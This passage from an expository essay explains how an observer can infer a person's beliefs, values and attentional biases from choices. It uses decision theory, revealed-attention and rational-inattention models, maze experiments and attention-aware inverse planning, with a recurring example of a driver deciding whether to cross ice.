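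The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same preferences also fit belief functions that aren't probabilities, if these are combined with some rule other than maximising expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg give the example of replacing each probability *p* below 1 with 1/(1 − *p*) − 2, which turns 0.5 into 0 and 0.9 into 8. Zynda responded by treating as real only what all these representations share. On this view, the driver may think a safe crossing more likely than a crash, but there is no fact about how much more likely.

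This saves the theorem by giving up much of what an observer wants to know. Meacham and Weisberg object that the size of a difference in confidence matters. People would immediately stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but they would hesitate between that second bet and the same bet on Dick Cheney. Zynda's view also leaves no way to say that one driver is more confident than another. Realists can keep those comparisons, but they need to explain which differences between representations are real. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* extends Zynda's example to work out when two representations are different ways of saying the same thing.

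### Charity

If preferences leave several combinations of belief and value open, we need another way to choose between them. In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), the philosopher David Lewis imagined someone who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including everything inside his head, and has to work out what Karl believes, desires and means. Lewis was asking how the physical facts determine the facts about belief, desire and meaning, not proposing a practical method. He thought the answer lay in common-sense principles about what people are like.

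Under one of them, which he called the Rationalization Principle, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, ideally by making it the act with the highest expected utility. Ruth's and Jane's mental states meet this requirement equally well. Under another, the Principle of Charity, we should represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to. Lewis says we should judge this by our own standards, since it would be no better to go by an opinion we don't hold.

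Charity allows Karl to disagree with us. Lewis asks that one method of learning from experience lead roughly to our beliefs given our evidence and to Karl's given his, and that one set of basic values do the same for desires. If every icy road Karl has driven on was harmless, we should expect him to think this one is too, since we would have made the same mistake. If he has often seen cars slide off the road and still drives across, a liking for risk becomes a better explanation. Charity also counts against the sign flip, because hardly anyone shares basic values with a person who wants to end up in a ditch. Charity is a normative assumption, though Lewis would add that it is part of what we mean by "belief" and "desire".

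*Radical interpretation and decision theory* (2021) raises two difficulties. Charitable interpreters with different beliefs and values would interpret the same person differently. And an interpreter can't apply charity until he already knows a good deal about the person's mind, including what evidence she has and how she would have judged it in advance. Lewis's programme therefore has to rely on decision theory to get started, but existing theorems don't settle the interpretation, don't apply to ordinary people, or need information the interpreter can't have.

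Lewis was willing to accept a little indeterminacy, such as that in the confused desires of a compulsive thief. He thought that if any more remained, we must have missed some constraints. In the driver's case, the hardest thing to establish is what evidence she had. The ice was in plain view, so an interpreter who assumes she saw it will expect her to believe the road is dangerous and explain her crossing by a taste for risk. If she never noticed the ice, a charitable interpreter would say she believed the road was clear.

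## The case that choices from different menus reveal attention

An observer can test what the driver noticed by changing her options. Suppose she takes the same road every morning, and he closes one of the others. If she then changes her route, she must have been considering the closed road, even though she never used it, because closing a road she didn't know about should make no difference. Economists have built a theory of attention on tests like this. They mostly study shoppers, and they call the options on offer a *menu*.

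### Removing an option

Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012), in *Revealed Attention*, assume that a person picks her favourite from her consideration set. They write Γ(*S*) for the options she considers on menu *S*, and call Γ an *attention filter* if, for every menu,

$$x \notin \Gamma(S) \;\Rightarrow\; \Gamma(S \setminus x) = \Gamma(S)$$

In words, taking away an option she hadn't noticed doesn't change which options she notices.

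Suppose the driver can get to work by a bridge, by the side road or over the ice. With all three open, she takes the bridge. When the observer closes the side road, she crosses the ice instead. If she had overlooked the side road, closing it would have left her considering the same routes as before, and she would have stayed with the bridge. So she must have noticed the side road, and since she still took the bridge when both were open, she prefers the bridge to the side road.

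It hasn't revealed everything. Suppose she also takes the bridge when only the ice is closed, and the side road when only the bridge is closed. Two rankings fit these choices:

| Routes open | Route she takes | What she considers if she ranks them ice, bridge, side road | What she considers if she ranks them bridge, side road, ice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | Bridge | Bridge, side road | All three |
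| Bridge, side road | Bridge | Both | Both |
| Side road, ice | Side road | Side road only | Both |
| Bridge, ice | Ice | Both | Ice only |

Both rankings put the bridge above the side road, but the ice could be her favourite route or her least favourite.

The assumption behind this is plausible in several situations. Someone who doesn't know she has overlooked a road can't react when it closes. Someone who deliberately decides which options to look into has no reason to change her selection when an option she skipped is removed, because she could already have looked into any of the others. The assumption also holds for people who read only the first page of search results. It can fail when options compete for attention, since removing one unnoticed jar from a crowded shelf may make another easier to see.

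Without some such assumption, even cautious inferences from choice can be wrong. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed that one option is better for a person than another if, when both are available, she sometimes chooses the first and never the second. Masatlioglu and colleagues imagine a supermarket customer who only visits the first aisle. The aisle holds two products, and *x* never appears there when *y* is in stock because both come in large boxes. She therefore never buys *x* when *y* is available, and she buys *y* when those two are the only products, so by Bernheim and Rangel's criterion *y* is better for her, even though she prefers *x*. When everything is in stock, the aisle holds *y* and *z*, and she buys *z*. When *y* sells out, *x* takes its place, and she buys *x*. When *z* sells out too, a fourth product appears and she buys that. The first change in her purchases shows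 that she prefers *z* to *y*, and the second that she prefers *x* to *z*, so she must prefer *x* to *y*.

The method works only on people whose choices look inconsistent. If the driver always takes the bridge when it is open and the side road otherwise, she may be choosing her favourite of all the routes, or she may never notice any route but the one she takes. Masatlioglu and colleagues suggest adding an assumption. For example, if she always considers at least two options, her choices between pairs of routes reveal her whole ranking. Eye-tracking might also show what she considered. *Limited attention and models of choice* (2025) gives more results on inferring which options people consider from choices that don't vary from one occasion to the next.

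### Attention that varies by chance

Most people's choices do vary, and the frequencies contain more information than any single choice. In the model that Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*, propose, a shopper notices each product *a* with a fixed probability γ(*a*), independently of the others. She buys her favourite among the products she notices, and buys nothing if she notices none. She therefore buys *a* from menu *A* when she notices it and misses everything she likes better:

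$$P(a \mid A) = \gamma(a) \prod_{b \in A,\; b \succ a} \bigl(1 - \gamma(b)\bigr)$$

The product runs over the items on the menu that she prefers to *a*.

Suppose a shop offers *x* and *y*, and she buys *x* 50% of the time, *y* 40% of the time and nothing 10% of the time. She may prefer either product:

| | If she prefers *x* | If she prefers *y* |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she notices *x* | 0.5 | 0.83 |
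| Chance that she notices *y* | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Buys *x* when the shop offers both | 0.5 | 0.6 × 0.83 = 0.5 |
| Buys *y* when the shop offers both | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Buys nothing when the shop offers both | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | 0.6 × 0.17 = 0.1 |
| Buys *x* when the shop offers only *x* | 0.5 | 0.83 |

No number of further visits to the same shop would show which column is right, but withdrawing *y* would. If she prefers *x*, she already buys it whenever she notices it, so taking *y* away makes no difference. If she prefers *y*, she will now buy *x* on the occasions when *y* would have tempted her away. (In that case she prefers the product she buys less often, so the more popular option isn't always the better liked.)

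The same test works for any number of products. Removing a product leaves the sales of everything she likes better unchanged and raises the sales of everything she likes less. The observer can also work out her attention without knowing her preferences, from how often she buys nothing. For any three products,

$$\gamma(x) = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{P(\text{nothing} \mid x, y)\; P(\text{nothing} \mid x, z)}{P(\text{nothing} \mid y, z)}}$$

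Say she notices *x*, *y* and *z* with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.6. She then buys nothing 10% of the time when offered *x* and *y*, 20% when offered *x* and *z*, and 8% when offered *y* and *z*. The formula gives 1 − √(0.1 × 0.2 / 0.08) = 0.5, which is the probability that she notices *x*.

Manzini and Mariotti prove that, if the model is correct and the observer knows how often a person picks each option from every possible menu, exactly one preference ranking and one set of attention probabilities fit those choices. They also show that the observer can test the model. For example, if it is correct, removing one option changes how often the person picks another by the same proportion, whatever else is on the menu.

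This result depends on the assumption that her attention to a product doesn't change with the menu. In a 2012 version of the paper, Manzini and Mariotti prove that without this assumption, every ranking fits every set of choice frequencies, provided that she picks each option at least occasionally. In the example, if *x* sells 50% of the time on its own, she seems to prefer *x*, but she could still prefer *y* if she notices *x* 83% of the time beside *y* and only 50% of the time when it stands alone. To support their assumption, Manzini and Mariotti cite van Nierop and colleagues, who found at most weak links between shoppers' attention to different brands.

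They also point out that γ may not measure attention at all. A diner who picks the fish 40% of the time may overlook it on the other days, or may only be in the mood for fish on 40% of days. Her orders would be the same in both cases, but a waiter who brought her the fish by mistake could tell the difference, because she would be pleased if she had overlooked it and annoyed if she hadn't wanted it. Even when choices uniquely identify a model's attention parameters, an observer needs some other reason to interpret them as attention.

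The option of choosing nothing also matters. Our driver has to get to work, so if she notices no route at first, she will presumably look again until she notices one. Manzini and Mariotti show that in this version of the model, her choices between two routes are consistent with either ranking of them, and with many different levels of attention under each ranking. Offering her one route at a time no longer reveals how likely she is to notice it, because she always takes it.

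### A weaker assumption about attention

Cattaneo, Ma and colleagues (2017), in *A Random Attention Model*, ask how much an observer can infer if he assumes far less. They write μ(*T* | *S*) for the probability that a person considers exactly the set *T* when the menu is *S*. Their only restriction, *monotonic attention*, is that removing an option outside *T* never makes *T* less likely:

$$\mu(T \mid S) \le \mu(T \mid S \setminus a) \quad \text{for every } a \in S \text{ that is not in } T$$

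The idea is that consideration sets compete for attention, so each is at least as likely to be the one considered when it has fewer rivals. Manzini and Mariotti's model satisfies this condition, as does any attention filter.

Under this assumption, a person prefers *a* to *b* if removing *b* makes her choose *a* less often. Her choices of *a* can be divided into those she made while considering *b* and those she made without considering it. Removing *b* can't make the second kind less frequent, because the consideration sets involved don't contain *b*. So if she chooses *a* less often overall, she must sometimes have considered both and chosen *a*.

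In the *attraction effect*, a well-known finding in marketing, adding a decoy that is clearly worse than one product makes people buy more of that product. An observer who knows only the sales figures could infer from this effect that buyers prefer the product to its decoy.

Under the weaker assumption of monotonic attention, many choices reveal nothing. In Manzini and Mariotti's model, removing an option never reduces the sales of another. If a shopper fits that model perfectly, an observer who assumes it can recover her entire ranking, but one who assumes only monotonic attention can't rank a single pair, because the shopper might never consider anything except the product she buys.

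But a stronger assumption can lead to a confident mistake. Cattaneo and colleagues describe a customer who likes *c* best, then *a*, then *b*. She does half her searches on a tablet, which shows two products at a time. When all three are available, it shows *b* and *a*, so she buys *a*. When *b* is unavailable, it shows *a* and *c*, so she buys *c*. The rest of her searches are on other devices and another search engine. Altogether, she chooses as follows:

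| Products available | Buys *a* | Buys *b* | Buys *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b*, *c* | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| *a*, *b* | 85% | 15% | |
| *a*, *c* | 15% | | 85% |
| *b*, *c* | | 30% | 70% |

These figures also fit another popular model, in which the probability of each possible consideration set is proportional to that set's fixed weight. An observer who assumed that model would conclude that she ranks the products *a*, *b*, *c*, although *c* is her favourite. An observer who assumed only monotonic attention would conclude correctly that she prefers *a* to *b*, because withdrawing *b* cuts her purchases of *a* from 50% to 15%, but would draw no conclusion about *c*.

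One intermediate assumption is that a customer offered only two options considers both at least as often as she considers either one alone. If that holds, she prefers whichever option she chooses more than half the time. In a simulation with five options and 26 menus, monotonic attention alone established the order of the bottom four, but not that the best option was better than any of them. Adding the assumption about pairs could settle that as well. It would also recover the whole ranking of the customer in the table, who buys *c* 85% of the time when the alternative is *a*, and *a* 85% of the time when the alternative is *b*. But if she did most of her searches on a smartphone, which shows only one product, she would usually buy whichever came first in the list, and an observer making the same assumption would rank her favourite last.

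These results all concern one person, or a group of people who have the same preferences and differ only in attention. In *A Random Attention and Utility Model*, Kashaev and Aguiar (2021) combine monotonic attention with preferences that differ across people. They need choices from only some of the possible menus, but they assume that the distribution of preferences in the population is stable.

### Price changes in place of menu changes

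Ten products can be combined into more than a thousand menus, and shops rarely withdraw products to see what their customers will do. But they often change prices. *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose* (Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, 2021) uses customers' responses to those changes to separate attention from preference.

Suppose people's insurance renews automatically each year, but they can switch to one rival plan. If they compare the plans every year, and a dollar matters equally to them in either, only the difference in price should affect whether they switch. Raising the price of their own plan by $100 should therefore cause as much switching as cutting the rival's price by $100. But if most of them look at the rival only when a higher bill prompts them to, they will respond more to the price rise than to the price cut.

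The size of this asymmetry measures the change in attention. Suppose that 22% of people end up in the rival plan after the cut and 33% after the rise. (These numbers are invented.) The gap between the prices is the same in both cases, so the same proportion of those who compare the plans should prefer the rival. The number who compare them must therefore be one and a half times as large after the rise. In a 2017 draft, Abaluck and Adams derive the general formula. Let *x*₀ and *x*₁ be the prices of the default plan and the rival, *s*₀ and *s*₁ their market shares, and μ the share of people who pay attention, which depends on *x*₀. For small price changes,

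$$\frac{\partial \ln \mu}{\partial x_0} = \frac{1}{s_1}\left(\frac{\partial s_1}{\partial x_0} - \frac{\partial s_0}{\partial x_1}\right)$$

This gives only the change in attention. To find its level, they work back from a price so high that everyone is attentive. If attention would have to quadruple to reach that point, a quarter of people are attentive now. But the method can't detect people who wouldn't look at the rival at any price, because inattention that doesn't respond to prices causes no asymmetry. That fits Bhattacharya and Martin's proof that demand can't distinguish stable inattention from dislike.

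Abaluck and Adams-Prassl prove similar results for markets with many products, where the chance of considering a product depends on its own characteristics, and for combinations of the two models. They tested the approach in a laboratory experiment in which people chose repeatedly from subsets of ten goods. Using only the choices, without the records of which goods were available, they accurately recovered both the participants' preferences and how often each good was available. In the 2017 draft, standard models' estimates of how one good's price affects demand for another had an average error two and a half times as large as that of their own model's estimates. The experiment tests the mathematics better than the psychology, because the experimenters decided which goods each person could choose, and inattention may not work in the same way.

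A second test in the draft used searches on the travel site Expedia, where the order of the hotels was random. The model implied that a hotel's position affected whether people noticed it but not how much they liked it, as one would hope. The model could also predict, from data on hotels in positions three to ten, which of them would gain most from moving into the top two.

The main application is Medicare Part D, the American government's prescription drug insurance programme, in which more than 90% of members stay in the same plan from year to year. Some economists have proposed a "smart default" that would move members automatically into cheaper plans and let them opt out. If members stay in their plans because getting used to a new one takes effort, they will opt out and the policy will have no effect. If they stay because they are inattentive, most will remain in the cheaper plan.

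Abaluck and Adams-Prassl found a high degree of inattention. Moving everyone to a cheaper plan would bring almost no benefit on average, because adjustment costs would roughly offset the savings, but moving only those who would save at least $300 would bring large benefits. In the 2017 draft, the estimated cost of switching was $1,000 to $1,400 in a model that assumed full attention and $0 to $300 in one that allowed for inattention. Ignoring inattention would therefore have made members seem several times as attached to their plans as they were.

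These estimates assume that the price of one plan doesn't affect how much a person values another. According to the draft, the same choices would also fit people who consider every plan but whose liking for each depends directly on the prices of the others. Economists usually rule this out, but it could be true. For example, someone who resents a $100 increase from her own insurer more than she welcomes a $100 discount from a rival would also respond more to the increase, even if she considered every plan.

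### Insurance choices under weaker assumptions

By contrast, the earlier study of car insurance deductibles finds only a range of possible preferences, but it even allows attention to depend on preferences. Barseghyan and colleagues conclude that most households must have overlooked some of the deductibles, because some households made choices that were suboptimal given the full set of options, and some choices violated the law of demand, which says that people should buy less of something as it gets more expensive.

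Data can also count against a convenient assumption about attention. *Risk Preference Types, Limited Consideration, and Welfare* (2023) examines 7,736 households that chose one deductible for collision cover and another for comprehensive cover, which insures against other damage to the car. Almost none of them chose a higher deductible for comprehensive cover than for collision cover. If households had noticed options independently for the two kinds of cover, some would have done so by chance. A model with independent attention could match the choices for each kind of cover separately, but not the pairs that households chose. A model in which households notice or overlook whole pairs of deductibles could match both.

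This flexibility makes other claims harder to test. Economists often want to know whether a household is equally averse to risk in both decisions. If they assume full attention, they can check whether a single level of risk aversion would lead the household to choose that pair of deductibles from all the pairs available. If they allow for limited attention, they need only find a level of risk aversion and a consideration set that would together lead to the choice, which is much easier.

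More precise answers are possible if some factor affects what people want but not what they notice. According to Abaluck and Adams-Prassl, the approach in *Discrete Choice under Risk with Limited Consideration* (Barseghyan, Molinari and Thirkettle, 2019) requires such a factor to vary to extremes. Prices are not such a factor if people look harder when more money is at stake.

Shopping websites offer another source of information, because some facts about a product are visible at once and others only after a click. Abaluck and Compiani (2026), in *A Method to Estimate Discrete Choice Models that is Robust to Consumer Search*, give conditions under which choices alone identify preferences in this setting. The economist must observe the facts hidden behind the click. A shopper who clicks on one product must also click on every product that looks better on the results page, and she must buy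 the best of the products she has clicked on.

Suppose a results page shows laptops' prices but not their battery life. A shopper who buys a laptop that looked worse on that page than another must have clicked on both, so she chose between them with full information. In standard models, every shopper has full information, so these models underestimate how much people care about battery life, since shoppers can't respond to the battery life of a laptop they never clicked on.

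### Attention as costly information

In the models so far, a shopper who considers a product knows everything relevant about it. But a driver who glances at the ice may get only a rough idea of how thick it is. In theories of *rational inattention*, she decides how closely to look by weighing the benefit of a better decision against the effort of looking.

The economists Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out what this implies for choices among a few options. Let *v* stand for the true values of the options, which the driver doesn't know until she looks, and let *P*(*i* | *v*) be the probability that she picks option *i* when the values are *v*. Let *P*ᵢ⁰ be her average probability of picking *i*, over all the values she thinks possible. The cost of looking is λ times the information her choice carries about the true values, so she maximises

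$$E\left[\sum_i P(i \mid v)\, v_i\right] - \lambda\, E\left[\sum_i P(i \mid v) \ln \frac{P(i \mid v)}{P_i^0}\right]$$

If she always picked *i* with the same probability, she wouldn't need to look, and the second term would be zero. Making her choice depend more closely on *v* raises both the benefit and the cost. The net gain from picking *i* slightly more often when the values are *v* works out as *v*ᵢ − λ ln(*P*(*i* | *v*)/*P*ᵢ⁰). At the best policy, this must be the same for every option she sometimes picks, since otherwise she could do better by shifting some probability from one option to another. Solving for the probabilities gives

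$$P(i \mid v) = \frac{P_i^0\, e^{v_i/\lambda}}{\sum_j P_j^0\, e^{v_j/\lambda}} = \frac{e^{(v_i + \lambda \ln P_i^0)/\lambda}}{\sum_j e^{(v_j + \lambda \ln P_j^0)/\lambda}}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/λ, except that each option's value has an extra term, λ ln *P*ᵢ⁰. If she expects an option to be good before she looks, *P*ᵢ⁰ is higher, and she chooses exactly as if the option were worth more to her.

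Suppose λ is 1, and crossing is worth 2 more than going round if the ice is sound and 2 less if it is thin. A trusting driver thinks the ice is sound 70% of the time. If she chooses how closely to look optimally, she expects to cross on 76% of mornings. This adds ln(0.76/0.24) = 1.17 to her log-odds of crossing, whatever the state of the ice. She therefore crosses 96% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is thin.

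Now take a wary driver who enjoys crossing more. She values crossing at 3.17 more than going round when the ice is sound and only 0.83 less when it is thin, but she thinks the ice is sound just 30% of the time. She expects to cross on half of all mornings, so she gets no extra term, and she too crosses 96% of the time on sound ice and 30% on thin ice. An observer who knew the state of the ice every morning still couldn't tell the two drivers apart.

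He could do so by changing their beliefs. If he convinced both drivers that the ice is sound half the time, the trusting driver would cross thin ice 12% of the time and the wary one 73% of the time. But he also has to know the cost of looking, λ, because value and λ affect a driver's choices only through their ratio. If both doubled, her choices would stay the same.

If the trusting driver became more than 88% sure that the ice was sound, looking would no longer be worth the effort, and she would cross every morning. Her behaviour would then reveal almost nothing about how much she dislikes the ditch, much like that of a driver who has never noticed the ice.

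### Testing whether people use attention well

Caplin and Dean (2015), in *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, ask whether any cost of attention, whatever its formula, could explain what a person does. For this they need *state-dependent stochastic choice data*, a record of how often she takes each action in each true state of the world. They also assume the analyst knows how likely each state is and how much she values each outcome.

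If she makes good use of whatever she has learned, she can't gain by replacing one of her actions with another wherever she takes it. Write π(*s*) for the probability of state *s* and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the value of taking action *a* in that state. For every action *a* she takes and every alternative *b*,

$$\sum_s \pi(s)\, P(a \mid s)\,\bigl[u(a,s) - u(b,s)\bigr] \ge 0$$

We could test the driver in a simulator, where she knows that the ice is sound half the time. She wins a prize if she crosses sound ice or avoids thin ice, and nothing otherwise. If she crosses 80% of the time when the ice is sound and 90% of the time when it is thin, she fails the test. The ice is more often thin than sound when she crosses, so she would win more often if she went round every time she now crosses. However hard she finds it to pay attention, that can't explain her choices, because she could make this change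 without looking any harder.

The other condition compares problems with different stakes. Suppose the prize is £5 in some rounds and £20 in others, and she decides correctly 90% of the time for £5 but only 70% of the time for £20. She wins an average of £4.50 in the first kind of round and £14 in the second, or £18.50 for one of each. If she had swapped her attention between the two kinds of round, the total would have been £21.50 for the same effort, so she allocated her attention badly, whatever its cost to her. More generally, the condition requires that she could not increase her total winnings by swapping her attention among any number of problems. Caplin and Dean prove that if her choices meet both conditions, some cost of attention explains them.

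If she is instead right 70% of the time for £5 and 90% of the time for £20, she passes, and the observer can put limits on the cost of her extra attention. Being right an extra 20% of the time would have won her an average of £1 more per round in the £5 rounds, and she didn't think that was worth the effort. In the £20 rounds it won her £4 more, and she did. The extra attention must therefore cost her between £1 and £4. More rounds at the same stakes wouldn't narrow this range, but rounds with a £10 prize might. Caplin and Dean also ran experiments that recorded choices in this form, and found that in simple cases people adjusted their attention to incentives as the theory predicts.

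The test covers many theories of attention, including rational inattention and search, but only because the experimenter sets the odds and the prizes and assumes he knows what the prizes are worth. Outside the laboratory, an observer has to infer those values as well. *Rationally Inattentive Inverse Reinforcement Learning Explains YouTube Commenting Behavior* (2019), by Hoiles, Krishnamurthy and Pattanayak, applies rational inattention in this setting, to people who comment on online videos.

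When the analyst doesn't know what a person values, any behaviour can satisfy both of Caplin and Dean's conditions. If every outcome is worth the same to her, no change of action or exchange of attention could make her better off. The same problem arises in Ng and Russell's original version of inverse reinforcement learning, where a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour. Ruling out this case requires some prior knowledge of what she values, such as that she would rather win the prize than not.

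## The case that a model of attention makes bias measurable

Caplin and Dean's test shows whether some cost of attention could explain a person's choices, but it doesn't predict what she will notice in a new situation. Cognitive scientists have a theory that, given her goal, predicts which objects she will include in her construal, the simplified version of the scene that she uses to plan. An observer can then treat any departure from the prediction as her attentional bias.

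### Planning in a simplified scene

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, call the theory *value-guided construal*. It starts from the idea that every extra object makes planning harder, so a person does better to leave some of them out. Let *C* be the set of objects in the driver's construal, and let π_*C* be the policy that would be best if the road contained only those objects. She works out π_*C* in the simplified scene but has to follow it on the real road, where the objects she left out can still affect her. The *value of representation* of a construal is

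$$\text{VOR}(C) = V(\pi_C) - |C|$$

*V*(π_*C*) is the reward she can really expect from following that policy, and |*C*| is the number of objects she has to keep in mind.

For the driver introduced at the start, the side road has a value of −2 and crossing the ice has a value of −2.7. If she leaves the ice out of her construal, the road looks clear and she crosses, so the value of representation is −2.7. If she includes it, she takes the side road, but attending to the ice subtracts 1, so the value of representation is −2 − 1 = −3. Including the ice would improve her plan by only 0.7, less than the 1 subtracted for attention, so an ideal planner with limited attention would leave it out. If the ditch meant a loss of 300 instead of 30, crossing would have a value of −27, and she would do far better to include the ice.

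### What people notice in mazes

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had a black cross in the middle and seven blue obstacles, and participants used the arrow keys to move a dot to a goal. In the model, each step and each obstacle in the construal carries a penalty of one unit, so an obstacle is worth including only if overlooking it would add more than one step.

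With seven obstacles, there are 128 possible construals. Ho and colleagues calculated the value of each one and assumed that people choose a construal with probability proportional to exp(VOR/0.1), which makes a construal that is one unit worse about 22,000 times less likely. To predict how aware people would be of a given obstacle, they added up the probabilities of all the construals that contain it.

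In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. On a scale from 0 to 1, their ratings rose by 0.13 for each standard-deviation increase in the model's prediction. The increase was 0.12 for another 162 people, who had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles vanished when they made their first move.

People may not remember accurately what they were aware of, so the next experiment tested their memory of the maze itself. It used four mazes with obstacles that affected the choice of route but lay far from the best route. Afterwards, 78 participants saw two possible positions for an obstacle and had to say which was real. Each standard deviation increase in the model's prediction raised the odds of a correct answer by about 90%. In another version, participants could see an obstacle only by moving the mouse over it,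 and each standard deviation increase roughly doubled the odds that they would uncover it.

Participants might have remembered some obstacles better simply because they had looked at them for longer or moved past them. To check this, Ho and colleagues tested two groups who didn't have to plan. One group of 88 people looked at the same patterns for the same length of time while doing an unrelated task, and another 80 people followed a trail of crumbs along routes that earlier participants had taken. Even after accounting for these groups' answers, adding the model's predictions improved the fit to what the planners remembered. Ho and colleagues also compared value-guided construal with ten other predictors, including an obstacle's distance from the route and how often standard search algorithms ran into it. They combined all of these in one statistical model and removed them one at a time.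 On each of nine measures, removing value-guided construal worsened the fit the most or second most.

### Where people depart from the theory

The theory predicts that an obstacle's neighbours matter only if they affect the best route. Da Silva Castanheira, Shea and Fleming (2025) reanalysed two of these experiments in *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* and found that attention spills over to nearby obstacles. People who were aware of an obstacle also tended to be aware of the two nearest to it, and less aware of those furthest away, even after allowing for each obstacle's relevance. A driver who attends closely to the ice might notice a harmless parked car beside it and miss something more important on the other side of the road.

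Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues ran a new experiment with 35 people, using an eye-tracker to check that participants kept their eyes on the centre of the screen. In all three datasets, the original theory predicted awareness better when most of the relevant obstacles were on the same side, left or right. To allow for spillover, the researchers averaged the theory's prediction for each obstacle with its predictions for neighbours within three squares. This "spotlight" version fitted all three datasets better overall. In the new experiment, it did better than the original on mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides but worse on the others.

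Some people also concentrated on one side whether or not the maze gave them a reason to. People who did this more in one kind of maze also tended to do it more in the other, with a correlation of 0.88. This is an attentional bias in the sense used here, because it is systematic and the importance of the obstacles doesn't explain it.

A more serious challenge is explaining how people could find a good construal at all. A driver cannot calculate what she would lose by ignoring the ice without taking the ice into account, which is the work that ignoring it was supposed to save. Ho and colleagues offer the theory as a standard for what people notice and leave open how they come to notice it. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a process that avoids the problem. A person imagines moving along a route, checks the scene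 just ahead, adds an object to her construal when the imagined route runs into it, and gradually forgets objects she no longer needs.

This "just-in-time" model fits the maze data better, especially in the experiments with hidden obstacles. Its predictions of how many people would uncover each obstacle correlated with the actual results at 0.88 and 0.95, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for value-guided construal. The two models did almost equally well at predicting memory of the obstacles, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93.

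Chen and colleagues then designed a task for which the theories make different predictions. Fifty people predicted which of five buckets a ball would land in after falling through a set of obstacles. The ball was certain to hit some obstacles, but these did not affect which bucket it landed in. It had about an even chance of hitting others, which would change the bucket. Value-guided construal predicts better memory for the obstacles that could change the bucket, and the just-in-time model predicts better memory for those the ball was certain to hit. Memory was better for the obstacles the ball was certain to hit. It correlated at 0.84 with the just-in-time model's predictions and at −0.65 with those of value-guided construal.

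An observer measures bias as a departure from what the theory predicts. If people notice everything on their imagined route, an observer who relies on value-guided construal will find a bias towards harmless objects in someone who has none.

### Working backwards from behaviour

The evidence from these mazes came from ratings, memory tests and mouse movements. The routes people took would have revealed much less. Da Silva Castanheira and colleagues report that participants solved 95% of the mazes within 20 seconds without straying far from the best path. An observer who sees only behaviour needs situations where overlooking something changes what people do.

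Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) study driving in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their method, attention-aware inverse planning, inverts value-guided construal to infer a driver's attentional biases from her behaviour when the observer already knows what she wants. Inverse reinforcement learning usually infers what she wants instead, on the assumption that she sees everything.

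They add a weight λ_*i* for each kind of object, such as ice, traffic cones or parked cars. A positive weight makes the driver more likely to notice that kind of object than its importance would justify, and a negative weight makes her less likely to. One of their examples is that someone who learned to drive in North Dakota may look out for ice by habit, while someone from southern California may not. If φ_*i*(*s*, *C*) is the number of objects of kind *i* in the construal, the probability that she starts a trip in situation *s* with construal *C* is

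$$P_\lambda(C \mid s) = \frac{\exp\left(\text{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C)\right)}{\sum_{C'} \exp\left(\text{VOR}(s,C') + \sum_i \lambda_i\,\phi_i(s,C')\right)}$$

This is the Boltzmann rule again, applied to construals instead of actions. It resembles a rule in an earlier paper, *Rational Simplification and Rigidity in Human Planning* (Ho, Cohen and Griffiths, 2023). In that paper's two experiments, with 377 and 294 participants, people avoided both complicated construals and switching from one construal to another.

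When there is only one object to notice, the formula becomes much simpler. Let Δ be the extra reward the driver can expect if she notices it. Then

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{notice})}{P(\text{overlook})} = \Delta - 1 + \lambda$$

For our driver and the ice, Δ is 0.7. With no bias, her log-odds of noticing the ice are −0.3, so she notices it on 43% of mornings. With a weight of −2 she notices it on 9%, and with a weight of +2 on 85%. If she always crosses when she overlooks the ice and always goes round when she notices it, an observer who sees her cross on 91% of mornings can infer a weight of −2.

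The weights are in units of reward. A weight of −10 on ice means that noticing a patch has to be worth 10 more before she is as likely to notice it as she would be with a weight of zero, as if the penalty for keeping it in mind had risen from 1 to 11. The zero point therefore depends on the assumed penalty. Someone who found every object three times as hard to keep in mind, but had no particular blind spots, would appear to have a weight of −2 on everything.

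The observer sees the driver's actions but not her construal, so he has to allow for all the construals she might have had. If ζ is a trip, with actions *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on in states *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its probability is

$$P(\zeta \mid \lambda) = \sum_C P_\lambda(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

For each construal, he multiplies the probability that she started with it by the probability that it would have led her to drive as she did, then adds up the results. He repeats this for every trip and looks for the weights that make all the trips together most probable.

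This works only if the observer knows the reward. Our driver with a weight of +2 notices the ice on 85% of mornings. A driver with no bias would do the same if a morning in the ditch had a reward of −52 instead of −30, because Δ would then be 2.7. Slightly changing the length of the side road wouldn't help the observer tell the two drivers apart, since it changes Δ by the same amount for both. Banerjee and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the observer the true reward, and leave inferring the reward and the bias together to work such as Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*.

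### A test on a grid

The first test used simulated drivers in a small grid world. A driver gets 100 points for reaching the goal, and loses 1 or 2 for each move and 10 for hitting a cone. A driver who hits a parked car or a wall loses 100 points, and the trip ends. Ice has no penalty itself, but 40% of the time it makes the car slip left or right, possibly into something else.

One scene has two patches of ice, and a driver who sees everything avoids both. A driver with a weight of −10 on ice drives over the first patch but avoids the second, where a slip could send her into a parked car. With a weight of −100, she drives over both. A moderate bias therefore affects her behaviour only where the danger is small enough.

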